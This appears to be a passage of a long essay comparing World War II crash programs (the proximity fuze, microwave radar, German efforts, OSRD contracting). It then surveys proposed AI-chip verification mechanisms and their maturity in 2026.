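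Kevin Allen, writing for Warfare History Network, reports that the British initially concentrated on photoelectric fuzes, which were better known and fitted into the large warheads of anti-aircraft rockets. Churchill was among those pushing for them.

Pye was not far behind the Americans, who had first picked up a signal throughout a shell's flight only about three months earlier. But Pye still had much to do to get from a reliable valve to a factory making thousands a day. Butement's project had been short of people and money since the start of the war, and the Tizard Mission had already given the circuit to the United States, which had more of both. A second production program would have used scarce engineers to make fuzes that Britain could get from the Americans, who designed some models specially for British forces. *Anti-Aircraft Fuse*, a New Zealand newspaper report of September 1945,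 gave the British Ministry of Supply's explanation that America's "greater industrial capacity" had produced all the radio fuzes used in action.

Britain could develop a new valve quickly when an experienced manufacturer took it on. Ciardiello, in *The Development of the British Cavity Magnetron*, gives much of the credit for the magnetron to Eric Megaw, who had been designing magnetrons at the General Electric Company's Wembley laboratories since the early 1930s. In May 1940 the company built three sealed tubes to the Birmingham design but did not test them until July. Megaw's own air-cooled version was already running in late June. He produced the eight-cavity version in a few weeks, with the six-cavity one as a backup, and ran one prototype for 210 hours until its heater broke. But Megaw needed only a handful of tubes, whereas a shell fuze was of little use unless factories could make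 its valves by the million.

### Who invented the fuze

The British claim to have invented the fuze rests on Butement's proposal of October 1939 and the rocket firings of June 1940. Britain filed for a patent in April 1942, and the Americans in September 1943. An American court eventually heard a case between Butement's group and a rival claimant named Varian. On 18 August 1967 Judge Alexander Holtzoff ruled that Butement, Shire and Thomson had invented the fuze.

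The ruling pleased Tuve, because Britain had waived its royalties and the US Navy saved millions of dollars. But he insisted that the British design was "not the one we made to work!" and said he had come up with the idea before seeing the British circuits.

These claims are compatible. Butement's proposal came more than nine months before Section T started work, so Britain has the better claim to the invention. Tuve may still have reached the idea independently, and the shell fuze that went into production was American.

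### German fuzes

Germany had a proximity fuze design at least as early. In November 1939 the Oslo Report, an anonymous leak of German secrets, gave British intelligence the design of a prototype that sensed a target by its effect on electrical capacitance. During the war German companies and institutes worked on more than 30 designs, and perhaps as many as 50. Some detected the sound of an aircraft's engines, some sensed electric fields and others used radio, but none of the designs saw service.

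Allard blames German organisation, not a lack of scientific ability. He argues that competing groups split up important projects, that military leaders did not clearly define what they wanted, and that authoritarian institutions discouraged ideas from below. Companies also found it hard to cooperate with each other and with the government. The fuze work was scattered across at least eight organisations, including AEG, Siemens, Rheinmetall-Borsig and an institute in Danzig.

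But Section T had also tried several kinds of fuze at once before settling on radio. If Allard is right, Germany had parallel teams but nobody with the authority to choose between them. Allard was a naval historian writing in the Applied Physics Laboratory's own journal. His argument is about German technology in general, and he does not trace where any particular German fuze project failed.

Other causes probably mattered too. Many of the German fuzes were for anti-aircraft missiles such as Wasserfall, which never entered service, so the fuzes could not have been used either. The expectation of a short war may have stopped earlier work. Fandom's *Proximity fuze*, a weak source, says that Rheinmetall halted its research in 1940 to free resources. If so, bombing did not cause the halt, because the British campaign did not begin in earnest until March 1942.

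Even a well-run German program would have needed an enormous number of valves. Factories made more than 16 million of the RV12P2000, the small valve that was standard in German military electronics. The 22 million American fuzes contained about 110 million valves, almost seven times as many. Germany might have built more valve factories if its leaders had wanted a fuze badly enough, but its radar programs were already short of valves.

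### Germany's lead in radar and its neglect of microwaves

At the start of the war Germany made a wider range of radars than any other country, and its sets had finer resolution and were more durable, according to the Office of Net Assessment's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study for the US Defense Department. The battleship Graf Spee put to sea in August 1939 with the first operational radar on any warship. Wilhelm Runge, who led radar development at the electronics company Telefunken, had worked out conical scanning by 1938, about three years before the Rad Lab's rooftop set tracked a light plane. Britain's coastal radars were cruder, but Britain, unlike Germany, had a system for getting their information to fighter pilots quickly.

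Some of what Allard says about German organisation applies to radar. The German navy hid its air-warning radar from the air force until July 1938, then tried to stop the air force from buying equipment from the radar's manufacturer. But Germany had gained its lead despite this rivalry, so rivalry cannot fully explain why Germany later fell behind.

German engineers knew the advantages of shorter waves. Rudolf Kühnhold, a navy researcher, tried a wavelength of 13.5 centimetres in the early 1930s, but his transmitter was too weak. In January 1939, lacking a powerful microwave source and enough engineers, the authorities decided to concentrate on longer waves.

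Some centimetre research evidently continued, because German accounts date its end later. A week after the surrender, Friend, Maddison and colleagues questioned Scherzer, a scientific controller of Germany's high-frequency research (*Interrogation of Prof. Scherzer of the BHF*, 1945). He said the work had run from 1939 to 1941, when confidence in victory led Germany to close every project that would take more than a year. A published description of a Russian cavity magnetron had reached Germany early in the war but aroused little interest.

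*Naxos, the History of a German Mobile Radar Direction Finder 1943-1945* (Bauer, 2004) describes a second round of closures as the war began to go badly. Hitler ordered an end to projects that could not reach the front within six months. Runge saw no use for centimetre radar anyway. He thought a target would reflect the narrow beam as a mirror does and return too little of it to the radar. A large flat sheet at an angle does this, but the curves and edges of an aircraft scatter some of the wave in every direction. Germany's centimetre laboratory closed at the end of November 1942. General Martini of the air force tried to get it reopened, but on 15 January 1943 the Air Ministry ruled that the closure was irrevocable.

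Optimism in 1941 and pressure in 1942 led to much the same rule against long projects. Britain nearly adopted a similar rule in 1940. Bernard Lovell, then working on early centimetre radar, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that the head of his laboratory, Albert Rowe, received an order to move all his staff to work on existing equipment. Lovell said that Rowe's deputy persuaded him to let a small group carry on. The deputy's intervention may account for part of the difference between the two countries.

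### Germany's response to the captured radar

On 3 February 1943, nineteen days after the Air Ministry's ruling, a British bomber carrying an H2S radar crashed near Rotterdam. Bauer (2009), in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*, reconstructed what followed from the minutes of the committee that Germany set up to respond:

| Date | Time since the crash | Result |
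|---|---|---|
| 22 February 1943 | 19 days | The committee held its first meeting |
| 17 March 1943 | 6 weeks | Telefunken had apparently made a working copy of the magnetron |
| June 1943 | 4 to 5 months | Engineers had nearly finished the first copy made with German valves and had flown a set that still used many British parts |
| 11 September 1943 | 7 months | Naxos, a receiver that showed the direction of British radars, made its first flight |
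| Mid-1944 | 17 months | The forces had about 35 sets of Berlin, a German radar based on H2S |
| May 1945 | 27 months | Industry had built about 500 Berlin sets, of which perhaps 100 were in use |

The copies' performance soon countered Runge's objection. In a trial that the committee discussed in October 1943, a copied H2S performed at least as well as German radars working at 80 and 20 centimetres, although it was a tenth as sensitive.

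At first the Germans moved about as fast as the Americans had. The Rad Lab flew its first radar a little less than six months after the British showed the magnetron in Washington, and after 17 months it was preparing to fit hand-built sets to ten bombers. The Germans had an easier task because they were copying a complete radar, while the Americans had received only the tube, but the Germans were working under bombardment. They started 29 months after the Americans, so most of their delay came before the crash.

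The two efforts diverged in production. By June 1943, 33 months after the magnetron reached Washington, American factories had delivered nearly 6,000 radars of Rad Lab design. Germany could not make enough magnetrons. In July 1943 the Sanitas company, which normally made X-ray equipment, was producing ten a week. Bombing destroyed the works around September, and Telefunken took over at no more than five a month, a fall of almost 90%. Supply was still very poor in February 1944.

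Bombing was only one cause of the shortages. Germany lacked good magnets, so some of the copied radars used magnets from British wrecks. By October 1943 Telefunken had built a 100-kilowatt magnetron, but had no pulse modulator powerful enough to test it. Making one experimental valve could stop a production line for a day. Engineers were so scarce that in March 1944 Field Marshal Milch ordered 150 of them into industry, to work on 3-centimetre radar during the week and attend lectures at weekends.

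### Comparing the three countries

Germany did complete one radar crash program in these months. Its night fighters needed a radar that the British could not jam, so Telefunken designed the SN2, with a wavelength of just over three metres. Output reached 200 sets by February 1944 and 1,000 by May, according to a British intelligence history cited in *Some Aspects of German Airborne Radar Technology, 1942 to 1945* (Centre for German Communication and related Technology, 2006). The first sets worked badly at short range, so aircraft had to carry an older radar as well. Even so, the SN2 escaped British jamming for nearly nine months and contributed to some of the German night fighters' greatest successes.

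The same company designed the SN2 and Berlin radars under the same government and the same bombing, yet by mid-1944 it had supplied 1,000 SN2 sets and 35 Berlin sets. The SN2 used the RV12P2000, which factories were already making in huge numbers. Berlin needed magnetrons, crystal detectors and other parts that Germany was only learning to make. This is the best evidence in the comparison that existing production of parts made a large difference. However, the SN2 was also a simpler radar, and Germany needed radar for night fighters more urgently than for bombers, so the supply of parts may not explain the whole gap.

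The comparison also helps distinguish a late start from slow work. Bombing and shortages held back German microwave radar after February 1943, but they do not explain the January 1939 decision or the 1941 closures. Allard also blames a general lack of urgency, but that does not fit the committee's first few months.

The fuze is harder to explain because the United States had several advantages at once: a single group in charge, several competing tube makers, plenty of money and factories beyond the range of bombers. Germany lacked most of these. Comparing the United States with Britain comes closer to isolating the effect of industrial capacity, because British scientists worked closely with the armed forces and Britain had the circuit first. But Britain chose to rely on American production, so nobody knows how long a British program would have taken. The comparison also cannot show how much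 having competing tube makers helped, because none of the three countries tried to mass-produce a shell fuze with only one tube maker.

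## Contracts, parallel teams and existing factories in both programs

The NDRC held its first meeting on 2 July 1940. It had eight members, no other staff and no laboratories, and it decided to pay universities and companies to do its research. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, call this a radical move for its time. The federal government was paying for little outside research except in agriculture. Earlier plans to fund more had stalled because scientists wanted independence and taxpayers wanted to know what their money bought.

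Hiring contractors was quicker than building new laboratories because the contractors already had facilities and staff. That summer the committee surveyed the universities and listed their facilities, researchers and current projects. The committee's divisions favoured contractors that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment, and put speed and quality ahead of cost and the fair distribution of money. Ten universities received 61.5% of the OSRD's research spending, and ten companies received another 12.5%. After Pearl Harbor the OSRD also surveyed industrial plants, partly so that a company that developed a device could go on to manufacture it.

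Project ideas came from the committee's own sections, the Army and Navy, or Allied governments. A section drew up a plan that estimated the cost and listed possible contractors, the committee voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. His first test was whether the project would help win the war then under way. He put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because the bomb had a better chance of being ready in time.

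### Paying for research at cost

An ordinary government purchase in 1940 began with a specification and an advertisement for bids. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (Owens, 1994) quotes a letter of December 1945 in which Bush explained that neither side of a research contract knew what the work would find or what it would cost. The contract therefore "cannot contain specifications", and the government could not invite competing bids. The contractor had to apply its skill to the problem and report the results, and it was paid whether or not it solved the problem.

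The OSRD reimbursed contractors for what they spent, including overhead, which is a project's share of general costs such as buildings, heating and bookkeeping. For example, a university that spent $100,000 on salaries and equipment for a project, and used $30,000 worth of its buildings and administration, would need $130,000 to break even. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) describes the arrangement as nominally "no gain, no loss". Contractors on these terms have little reason to economise, but in wartime a delay could do more harm than some waste.

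The contracts also let work start early. Officials could review a proposal within a week and send a letter of intent, and contractors usually began work weeks or months before signing the contract. The NDRC approved the Rad Lab in October 1940 and the physicists started work in November, but the contract took several more months to settle.

The Rad Lab's first contract was for $455,000. By the end of the war, MIT's OSRD contracts totaled $106.8 million, or 23.1% of the agency's research spending, and 94% of that money went to the Rad Lab. The laboratory cost about $100 million, roughly 220 times its first contract. Nobody had to commit that sum in 1940, because the OSRD wrote short contracts, often for six months, on the informal understanding that it would extend them if the work went well.

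Counts of the contracts differ. Gross and Sampat's 2022 study gives a total of more than 2,500 for the whole OSRD, but the groups it lists (1,500 from the NDRC, 570 for medicine and about 100 for atomic fission) add up to only about 2,170. *Inventing the Endless Frontier*, their 2020 paper, gives more than 2,200, which is close to that sum. For radar, the 2022 study counts 183 contracts worth $156.9 million. The dollar total is larger than the Rad Lab's $100 million partly because it includes radar jamming, which moved to a separate laboratory at Harvard. The contract count leaves out the Army's and Navy's own orders for radar sets, so it should not match the number of manufacturers the Rad Lab dealt with.

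By the same figures, the Research Construction Company received 8.2% of the radar money, or about $12.9 million. This is close to the $12 million that Research Corporation gives for the company's wartime output, which makes it more likely that other firms made much of the $30 million of hand-built "red-ticket" radar equipment.

Owens is more critical of the contracts. He argues that they let Bush mobilise private laboratories quickly but also set off an uncontrolled spread of arrangements between government and private organisations, which undercut Bush's hopes for civilian oversight after the war. That is a serious drawback, but most of the harm came after 1945, and it doesn't weaken the case for using contracts to save time.

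### The short and long patent clauses

The NDRC's first contracts let the committee decide who would own any invention from the work. Several companies refused to sign. They had spent years and their own money building their knowledge, and the NDRC was asking them to put their best people on its problems at cost. Under the clause, a company might lose the right to use its own employees' invention while the government licensed it to a competitor.

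After long negotiations, the committee offered these companies a different clause, known as the long form. It gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention. The government received a permanent, royalty-free licence to make and use the invention for military and defence purposes, though it had wanted a licence for all government purposes. If the contractor chose not to apply for a patent, the government could apply instead, and the contractor could still use the invention for free.

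The original clause became the short form, which the OSRD reserved for projects in which the government supplied much of the equipment, staff or training, including the Rad Lab. The government owned the patents unless it chose not to apply for them, in which case the contractor could. Contracts on these terms received about 86% of the radar money. On other projects, companies that brought their own knowledge could keep their inventions.

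The OSRD's own technical staff also had to give up their rights to inventions they made on the job. Kreeger's *The Control of Patent Rights Resulting from Federal Research* quotes Bush's view that this helped contractors trust the staff. A company could show a visiting OSRD engineer an unfinished idea without worrying that the engineer would patent an improvement to it.

Under a different law, a patent dispute could make a fuze or a radar more expensive but could not stop its production. Chappell and Kenyon explain in *Patent Costs of Military Procurement in Wartime* that since 1918 a patent owner had been unable to get a court order stopping a company from supplying the government, and could only claim reasonable compensation from the government afterwards. Some companies also gave the government free use of their patents for the rest of the war. In return, the government agreed not to make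 them cover patent claims on the communications equipment it bought from them.

Kreeger, who edited a 1947 report on patents for the US Attorney General, objected that most inventions from federal research ended up with private industry. Senator Harley Kilgore made a similar complaint during the war and believed that the patent terms had slowed technical progress. Private ownership may well have been unfair to taxpayers, but the companies' refusal to sign the first clause is evidence against Kilgore's claim that the terms slowed progress. Without the long form, the NDRC would have had to find other contractors or negotiate for longer.

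### Who paid for production

Research cost far less than production in both programs. The OSRD authorised $26.4 million for Section T over the whole war, while the Navy's fuze contracts came to about $1.01 billion, or $38 for each dollar of research. The Rad Lab's $100 million led to $1.5 billion of radar production, a ratio of 15 to 1. The OSRD could pay for pilot lines and small batches of radars, but the Army and Navy had to pay for the rest of production from their own budgets.

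The OSRD could not have paid for the fuzes itself. The Harvard Crimson's *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research* reports that Congress passed the agency's 1944 budget of $135,982,500 without cuts, but that was less than a seventh of what the Navy committed to fuzes alone.

The services could also place orders faster than in peacetime. Before the war, they had to advertise their requirements and accept the lowest bid. Chappell and Kenyon describe a case in which the War Department called for bids on a patented lifeboat, had to buy it from a competitor of the patent owner, and later lost an infringement claim. Laws passed in July 1940 and December 1941 let the services negotiate directly with a company they chose. The Signal Corps ordered the SCR-584 about two months after its formal trials began, which would have left little time for competing bids.

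A manufacturer therefore had a customer with money before it had a finished product. This was especially important for the fuze, which nobody else would have bought. The Navy also paid for some factories, so the manufacturers did not have to risk all the money themselves.

### The odds with five tube makers

Scherer's formula for parallel approaches gives a rough idea of what the Navy gained by having five tube makers. Suppose each of five companies has a one-in-five chance of designing a tube that it can make in huge quantities, and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is

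1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67

Paying five companies instead of one would raise the Navy's chance of getting its tubes from 20% to 67%. The fifth company would account for 8 percentage points of that increase.

That extra chance was probably cheap. All of Sylvania's OSRD contracts together came to $3.1 million. Five companies at that price would have cost $15.5 million, about 1.5% of the value of the Navy's fuze contracts, and the Navy could not use the rest without a tube.

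The one-in-five figure matches what happened, since only Sylvania could make enough good tubes, but the real chances were not known. One success in five attempts is statistically compatible with a true chance of anything from under 1% to about 70% per company. If each company's chance had been 5%, five of them would have had only a 23% chance of producing at least one success. At 50% each, they would have had a 97% chance, and the Navy could have managed with fewer companies.

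Nor were the chances independent. All the companies were trying to meet the same requirement, and they depended on the same wartime supplies of materials and skilled people. A shared problem could have defeated all of them. Suppose there was an even chance of such a problem, and that without it each company had a 40% chance of success. Each company would still have a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success would be

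0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5) = 0.46

The shared risk greatly reduces the benefit of the extra companies. Adding more would not help much, since even a hundred could not raise the chance above 50%. Varying the designs and suppliers would help more than adding companies that do the same thing.

Sylvania joined the tube work about a year after Raytheon and Hytron, when Section T had already tested many tubes and knew more about why they broke. Sylvania may therefore have succeeded partly because of what Section T had learned from earlier tubes, an effect the calculation leaves out.

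Radar relied less on parallel teams. Gross and Sampat find that its engineers mostly improved one version after another, whereas the atomic, malaria and penicillin programs pursued several approaches at once. They suggest this was because the science was further along, particularly once Britain had supplied the magnetron, so the remaining work was mainly refinement. Bell's backup design for the gun-laying radar was an exception. If engineers learn a lot from each version that helps with the next, a single team that builds quickly may do better than several that start from scratch.

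Paying for rival approaches can also delay the one that works. During the war the OSRD supported attempts to make penicillin synthetically while companies were learning to produce it from mould. The government wanted those companies to build large plants, but a successful synthetic process would have made them obsolete. Gross and Sampat report claims that this risk made companies slower to invest. The Navy reduced a similar risk for fuze manufacturers by paying for factories itself.

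### What American factories could already make

Before the war, American industry made 600,000 radio tubes a day, or 150 million a year at 250 working days. At that rate, it would have needed about nine months to make the tubes for all 22 million fuzes, which had five each. A cheap table radio of the time typically had five tubes too, so the industry's output was enough for 120,000 of these radios a day. The tubes in a fuze, unlike those in a table radio, had to survive being fired from a gun.

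The fuze program had many existing products and factories to convert. Section T's engineers began with hearing-aid tubes already on the market, and the Navy's first fuze manufacturer, Crosley, already made household radios. Less obvious conversions included a plant that had made Christmas lamps.

But a lot was new, including National Carbon's battery plant and much of the workforce. Existing industry mainly contributed managers, engineers, machine tools and a network of suppliers. It had no assembly lines that could switch to fuzes as soon as an order arrived.

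Microwave radar had less to build on. Few companies had the equipment and experience to make it, and those companies were already busy with other war orders. Drawing on an earlier history of wartime radar, Gross and Sampat report that other companies had to train engineers, obtain specifications and test equipment, and design special tools before they could start. The services gave them small "educational orders" to learn on before the large ones, and some companies had to work out new ways of packing and shipping the finished equipment.

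Crosley started full production of the fuze about eight months after receiving its production order, while the first factory-built SCR-584 came 13 months after its order. The difference is consistent with the idea that experience with similar products saves time, but the comparison is weak because Crosley had already been running a pilot line and the SCR-584 was a far larger and more complicated machine. In Germany, radars made from standard valves reached the forces much faster than microwave sets, which also suggests that such experience saves time.

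### How long the two programs took

The table gives approximate months since Section T began work in August 1940 (for the fuze) and since the Rad Lab began work in November 1940 (for the SCR-584).

| Milestone | Shell fuze | Months | SCR-584 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test of a working model | Radio signal throughout a shell's flight, April 1941 | 8 | Rooftop radar follows a light plane, May 1941 | 6 |
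| Successful military trial | Firing over water, January 1942 | 17 | Fort Monroe, February 1942 | 15 |
| Production order | January or February 1942 | 17–18 | April 1942 | 17 |
| First factory output | September 1942 | 25 | May 1943 | 30 |
| First combat | January 1943 | 29 | February 1944 | 39 |
| Large-scale output | 40,000 a day, end of 1944 | 52 | Sets arriving in numbers in Britain, summer 1944 | 43–45 |

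The two programs took almost exactly as long to get from the first work to a production order, but the fuze reached combat 10 months sooner than the SCR-584 radar. Most of the time the radar took to reach combat came after the Army had decided to buy it.

These dates only partly support the idea that such programs took two to three years. Both devices came off a production line within that time, and the fuze also reached combat. But the SCR-584 took more than three years to reach combat, and fuze production took more than four to reach 40,000 a day. Factories were only part of the reason fuze production took that long. Engineers also had to design many new models for the Army and the British, and the Combined Chiefs barred most uses of the fuze over land until late 1944.

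Baxter records that before the war, experts generally assumed a new weapon would take at least four years to go from first idea to quantity production. The fuze beat that estimate comfortably if 500 a day counts as quantity production, but not if the term means enough for armies as well as ships.

The result also depends on the starting date chosen. Section T and the Rad Lab both began with ideas that others had already worked on. A radio fuze reached combat 39 months after Butement's proposal in October 1939. The SCR-584 reached combat 51 months after Randall and Boot sketched the cavity magnetron in November 1939. Anyone who uses the wartime programs to predict how long a new one will take should first ask how much of the early work is already done.

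### Projects that failed or came too late

The fuze and the SCR-584 are also famous because they worked. If the government starts 20 projects, each with a 20% chance of reaching combat within three years, about four will succeed. A historian who studies only those four will find that every project took less than three years, although a new project would still have only a 20% chance of doing so. The war also ended too soon for a device that needed six years to be used in it, so the wartime successes were bound to look fast.

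Many other OSRD projects turned out differently. Some chemists promised synthetic penicillin within months, but its structure proved harder to work out than they expected. The OSRD closed the program after production from mould succeeded. Its malaria program supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. One of them, chloroquine, became an extremely important drug, but only after the war. During the war, troops used atabrine, which had been on sale before the war.

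In the atomic program, the OSRD backed five ways of making material for a bomb. By the spring of 1943 it had given up on separating uranium with centrifuges, and it dropped the heavy-water method of making plutonium soon afterwards. Backing both was sensible when no one could tell which method would work, but an engineer assigned to either in 1942 would have had no usable result by the end of the war. The photoelectric shell fuze was a similar case. The mortar fuzes and the factory-built MEW radars came too late.

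Bush acknowledged "blocked programs, and futile efforts" in his foreword to Baxter's history. Gross and Sampat count the OSRD's contracts, patents and spending, but they do not give the share of projects that produced something useful before the war ended. Without that figure, nobody can estimate a typical OSRD project's chance of success. The fuze and the SCR-584 show how fast a crash program can go, but their speed may not be typical.

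Gross and Sampat also warn that some of the evidence comes from people who ran the programs and had their own views about how the government should fund science after the war. That applies to much of the history of the fuze and the Rad Lab, since Porter, Tuve and DuBridge were describing their own work and Baxter was the OSRD's official historian. Their dates and production figures are easier to check than their explanations of why the programs went well.

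The OSRD had other advantages that a new agency might lack. Its budget was effectively unlimited, and Bush could go directly to the president. By October 1941 its projects already involved 78% of the country's leading physicists, many of whom saw the war as an emergency that justified dropping their own research. They could also draw on a large stock of basic science. James Conant, who ran the NDRC after Bush moved up to the OSRD, thought basic research should be done before a crisis.

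The OSRD's customers, the Army and Navy, could order their own people to use a new device and had relatively little existing equipment to replace. Gross and Sampat contrast this with climate change, where private companies and households around the world would have to adopt the new technology, often by replacing expensive equipment that still works. They think the OSRD's methods are most useful in an acute crisis.

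## Proposed verification features for AI chips and their state in 2026

The verification features proposed for AI chips are at very different stages of development. The gap between them is roughly the gap between the proximity fuze in late 1940, when Section T had little more than tough radio tubes, and in September 1942, when full-scale production began. Checking a chip's location takes little more than software, and Nvidia already has a version in use. A signed report of what a chip is running requires security hardware that some chips already contain, though not in a form that would stop a determined government. Limiting how many chips can work together requires encrypting the links between them. The hardest proposal is a general-purpose device that could check many rules, including rules written after the chip left the factory.

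### Checking location by signal delay

A location check works much like a radar, with a reply in place of the echo. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, often called a ping, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be. No signal can cover more than about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance in kilometres is at most

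300 × t / 2

Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Beijing would take at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away.

A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer, so a fast reply rules out distant places. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy, so it gives an inspector a reason to look but proves nothing by itself. Each millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server, so the servers need to be near the chips. Using several servers narrows the location, because the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32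 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels that distance and back in about 0.2 milliseconds.

Satellite positioning would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

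Estimates of the cost differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, judges that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method has significant shortcomings. The lower figure may cover only the software, while CSET had in mind a national system with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes options for checking exported chips that a government could introduce in about a year.

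The method depends on the key staying secret. If smugglers extracted it, they could leave a small computer in the permitted data centre to answer for a chip that was somewhere else. Even when the chip itself answers, the method doesn't show what it is computing, and an agreement to limit AI training would need that information.

### Signed reports of what a chip is running

Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which the hardware keeps evidence of the software it runs. At start-up, the hardware calculates a hash of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs the hash with a secret key. It then uses a temporary key to sign the code and data that the operator loads. An auditor with the full logs can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the signed ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie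 and Aarne, 2025) reports that in April 2025 two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were working on such records to show how a developer had trained a model.

Another method is to store hashes of the chip's memory at random moments. The developer would later give the auditor the matching memory contents, along with the code and data used to get from each snapshot to the next. With either method, the auditor would learn a lot about the model. To avoid this, software in the protected mode could check the logs instead and sign a certificate that the training run had followed the rules.

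A signed report covers only the work a chip does in its protected mode, and the owner can still run other software outside that mode. An auditor would therefore need an account of all of the chip's time, including the hours that no report covers.

The hardware was also not ready for a hostile owner. Nvidia's version, Confidential Computing, was in early release in April 2025 and worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it could resist sophisticated physical attacks. In one such attack, the owner disturbs a chip's supply voltage just as the chip checks a signature, so that it accepts software it should reject. These environments were much like the hearing-aid tubes that Section T bought in late 1940, which were good commercial products designed for gentler conditions.

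### Limiting how many chips can work together

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A rule could limit how many chips may exchange data this way, and encryption could enforce it. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, the operator first declares which chips need to send data to which. A security processor beside each chip then requests permission from an outside authority or checks a stored list of approved partners. It generates a random key, encrypts everything its chip sends, and shares the key only with the approved partners, so no other chip could read the data.

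The cost depends on which links the chips encrypt. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 simple operations for each byte. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 2 × 10^15 such operations a second, and its links to neighbouring chips carry 900 billion bytes a second. Encrypting all of that traffic would take

900 × 10^9 × 75 / (2 × 10^15) = 0.034

or about 3% of the chip's computing power. The connection towards the wider network carries 128 billion bytes a second and would take only 0.5%. Encrypting everything that moves between the chip and its memory would take 11%.

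Each chip would use one key for all its partners to save effort. An attacker who broke into a single security processor could then read messages from or impersonate every chip that sent data to it. Most of the parts exist, since modern network cards already contain fast encryption circuits. But the scheme for approving groups of chips was still a proposal in 2025, a stage similar to that of the shell fuze in the autumn of 1940.

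### The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would combine these functions in one device whose rules could change after installation. Its two main parts would be a guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip and checks that it follows the rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the processor and the chip from tampering. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the reports that set out the design.

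The guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip because a rival government is unlikely to trust a chip whose design is a trade secret. A small processor could have a published design, and inspectors could check randomly chosen samples against it. The processor would check compliance with the rules inside the data centre and send out only a signed certificate, so details of the model would stay with the developer. It would accept new rules only if enough of the parties to an agreement had signed them. If the agreement required four signatures out of five, no single government could change the rules or block a change.

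If the parties only want to verify what has happened, a tamper-evident enclosure is sufficient, because inspectors would find the damage later. Seals and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material might be enough. If the parties also want to prevent forbidden work, the enclosure has to respond to tampering at once. For example, a mesh of fine wires in its walls could detect drilling and trigger a voltage surge that destroys the chip. Either type has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from each chip without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne think that governments could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, but find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

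### The Interlock and the network card

The guarantee processor needs reliable information about the AI chip. A flexHEG prototype measures the chip's power consumption in detail. These measurements are difficult to fake without altering the hardware and can help identify the type of work the chip is doing, but they do not show exactly what it is calculating.

The stronger proposal is an Interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. The guarantee processor could read this traffic and stop it if necessary. Because the Interlock controls the only route in and out, its designers would not have to understand or trust the inside of the chip. They could therefore adapt it to a new type of chip more quickly, and the chip's maker could keep more of its design secret.

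An Interlock close to the chip would have to be very fast, because an H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, more than 20 times the traffic on its connection to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour putting the Interlock in the network interface controller, the card that connects a server's chips to those in other servers. This card is on the data path and often has its own processors and encryption circuits. It is also replaceable, and Amazon was already fitting its own cards to Nvidia systems. An outside team might be able to build a suitable card without redesigning the AI chip.

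Traffic that stays on the faster links inside a server or rack would not pass through the network card. The card can read the chips' memory directly, but those readings pass through several other components, and a sophisticated attacker might falsify them. The largest cloud companies would also have to replace network equipment they designed themselves, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be possible but costly.

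### Counting training operations across many chips

The number of operations used to train a model roughly indicates its capabilities, so an agreement might limit that number. Counting operations on one chip is fairly easy, but adding up the counts from thousands of chips is harder because the same work can be counted more than once.

Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. B does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 operations.

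Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each Interlock keep a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data. Each Interlock attaches its whole log to everything it sends. When an Interlock receives a log, it adds entries for any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for the rest. In the example, both logs end up with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so a log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips normally exchange.

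A developer could try to get round the limit by stopping a run just below it, exporting the partly trained model and bringing it back as "training data" for a new run. To prevent this, the Interlock would record a hash of all incoming data and accept a large amount only if an auditor had confirmed where it came from or there was proof that it was already several months old. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted 10^27 would need ten runs with nine delays between them, which would take at least 27 months. Petrie and Aarne count ten delays and get 30 months.

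To check rules more complicated than counting, the guarantee processor would need a compute graph, a record of every operation and data transfer that contributed to a result. The developer's software would declare each step as it happened, and the guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of the steps and check whether the answers matched. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the processor about 1/192 of the power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If that allowed it to repeat one operation in 192, a developer who falsified 1,000 operations would have about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection, provided the processor was reading the true data.

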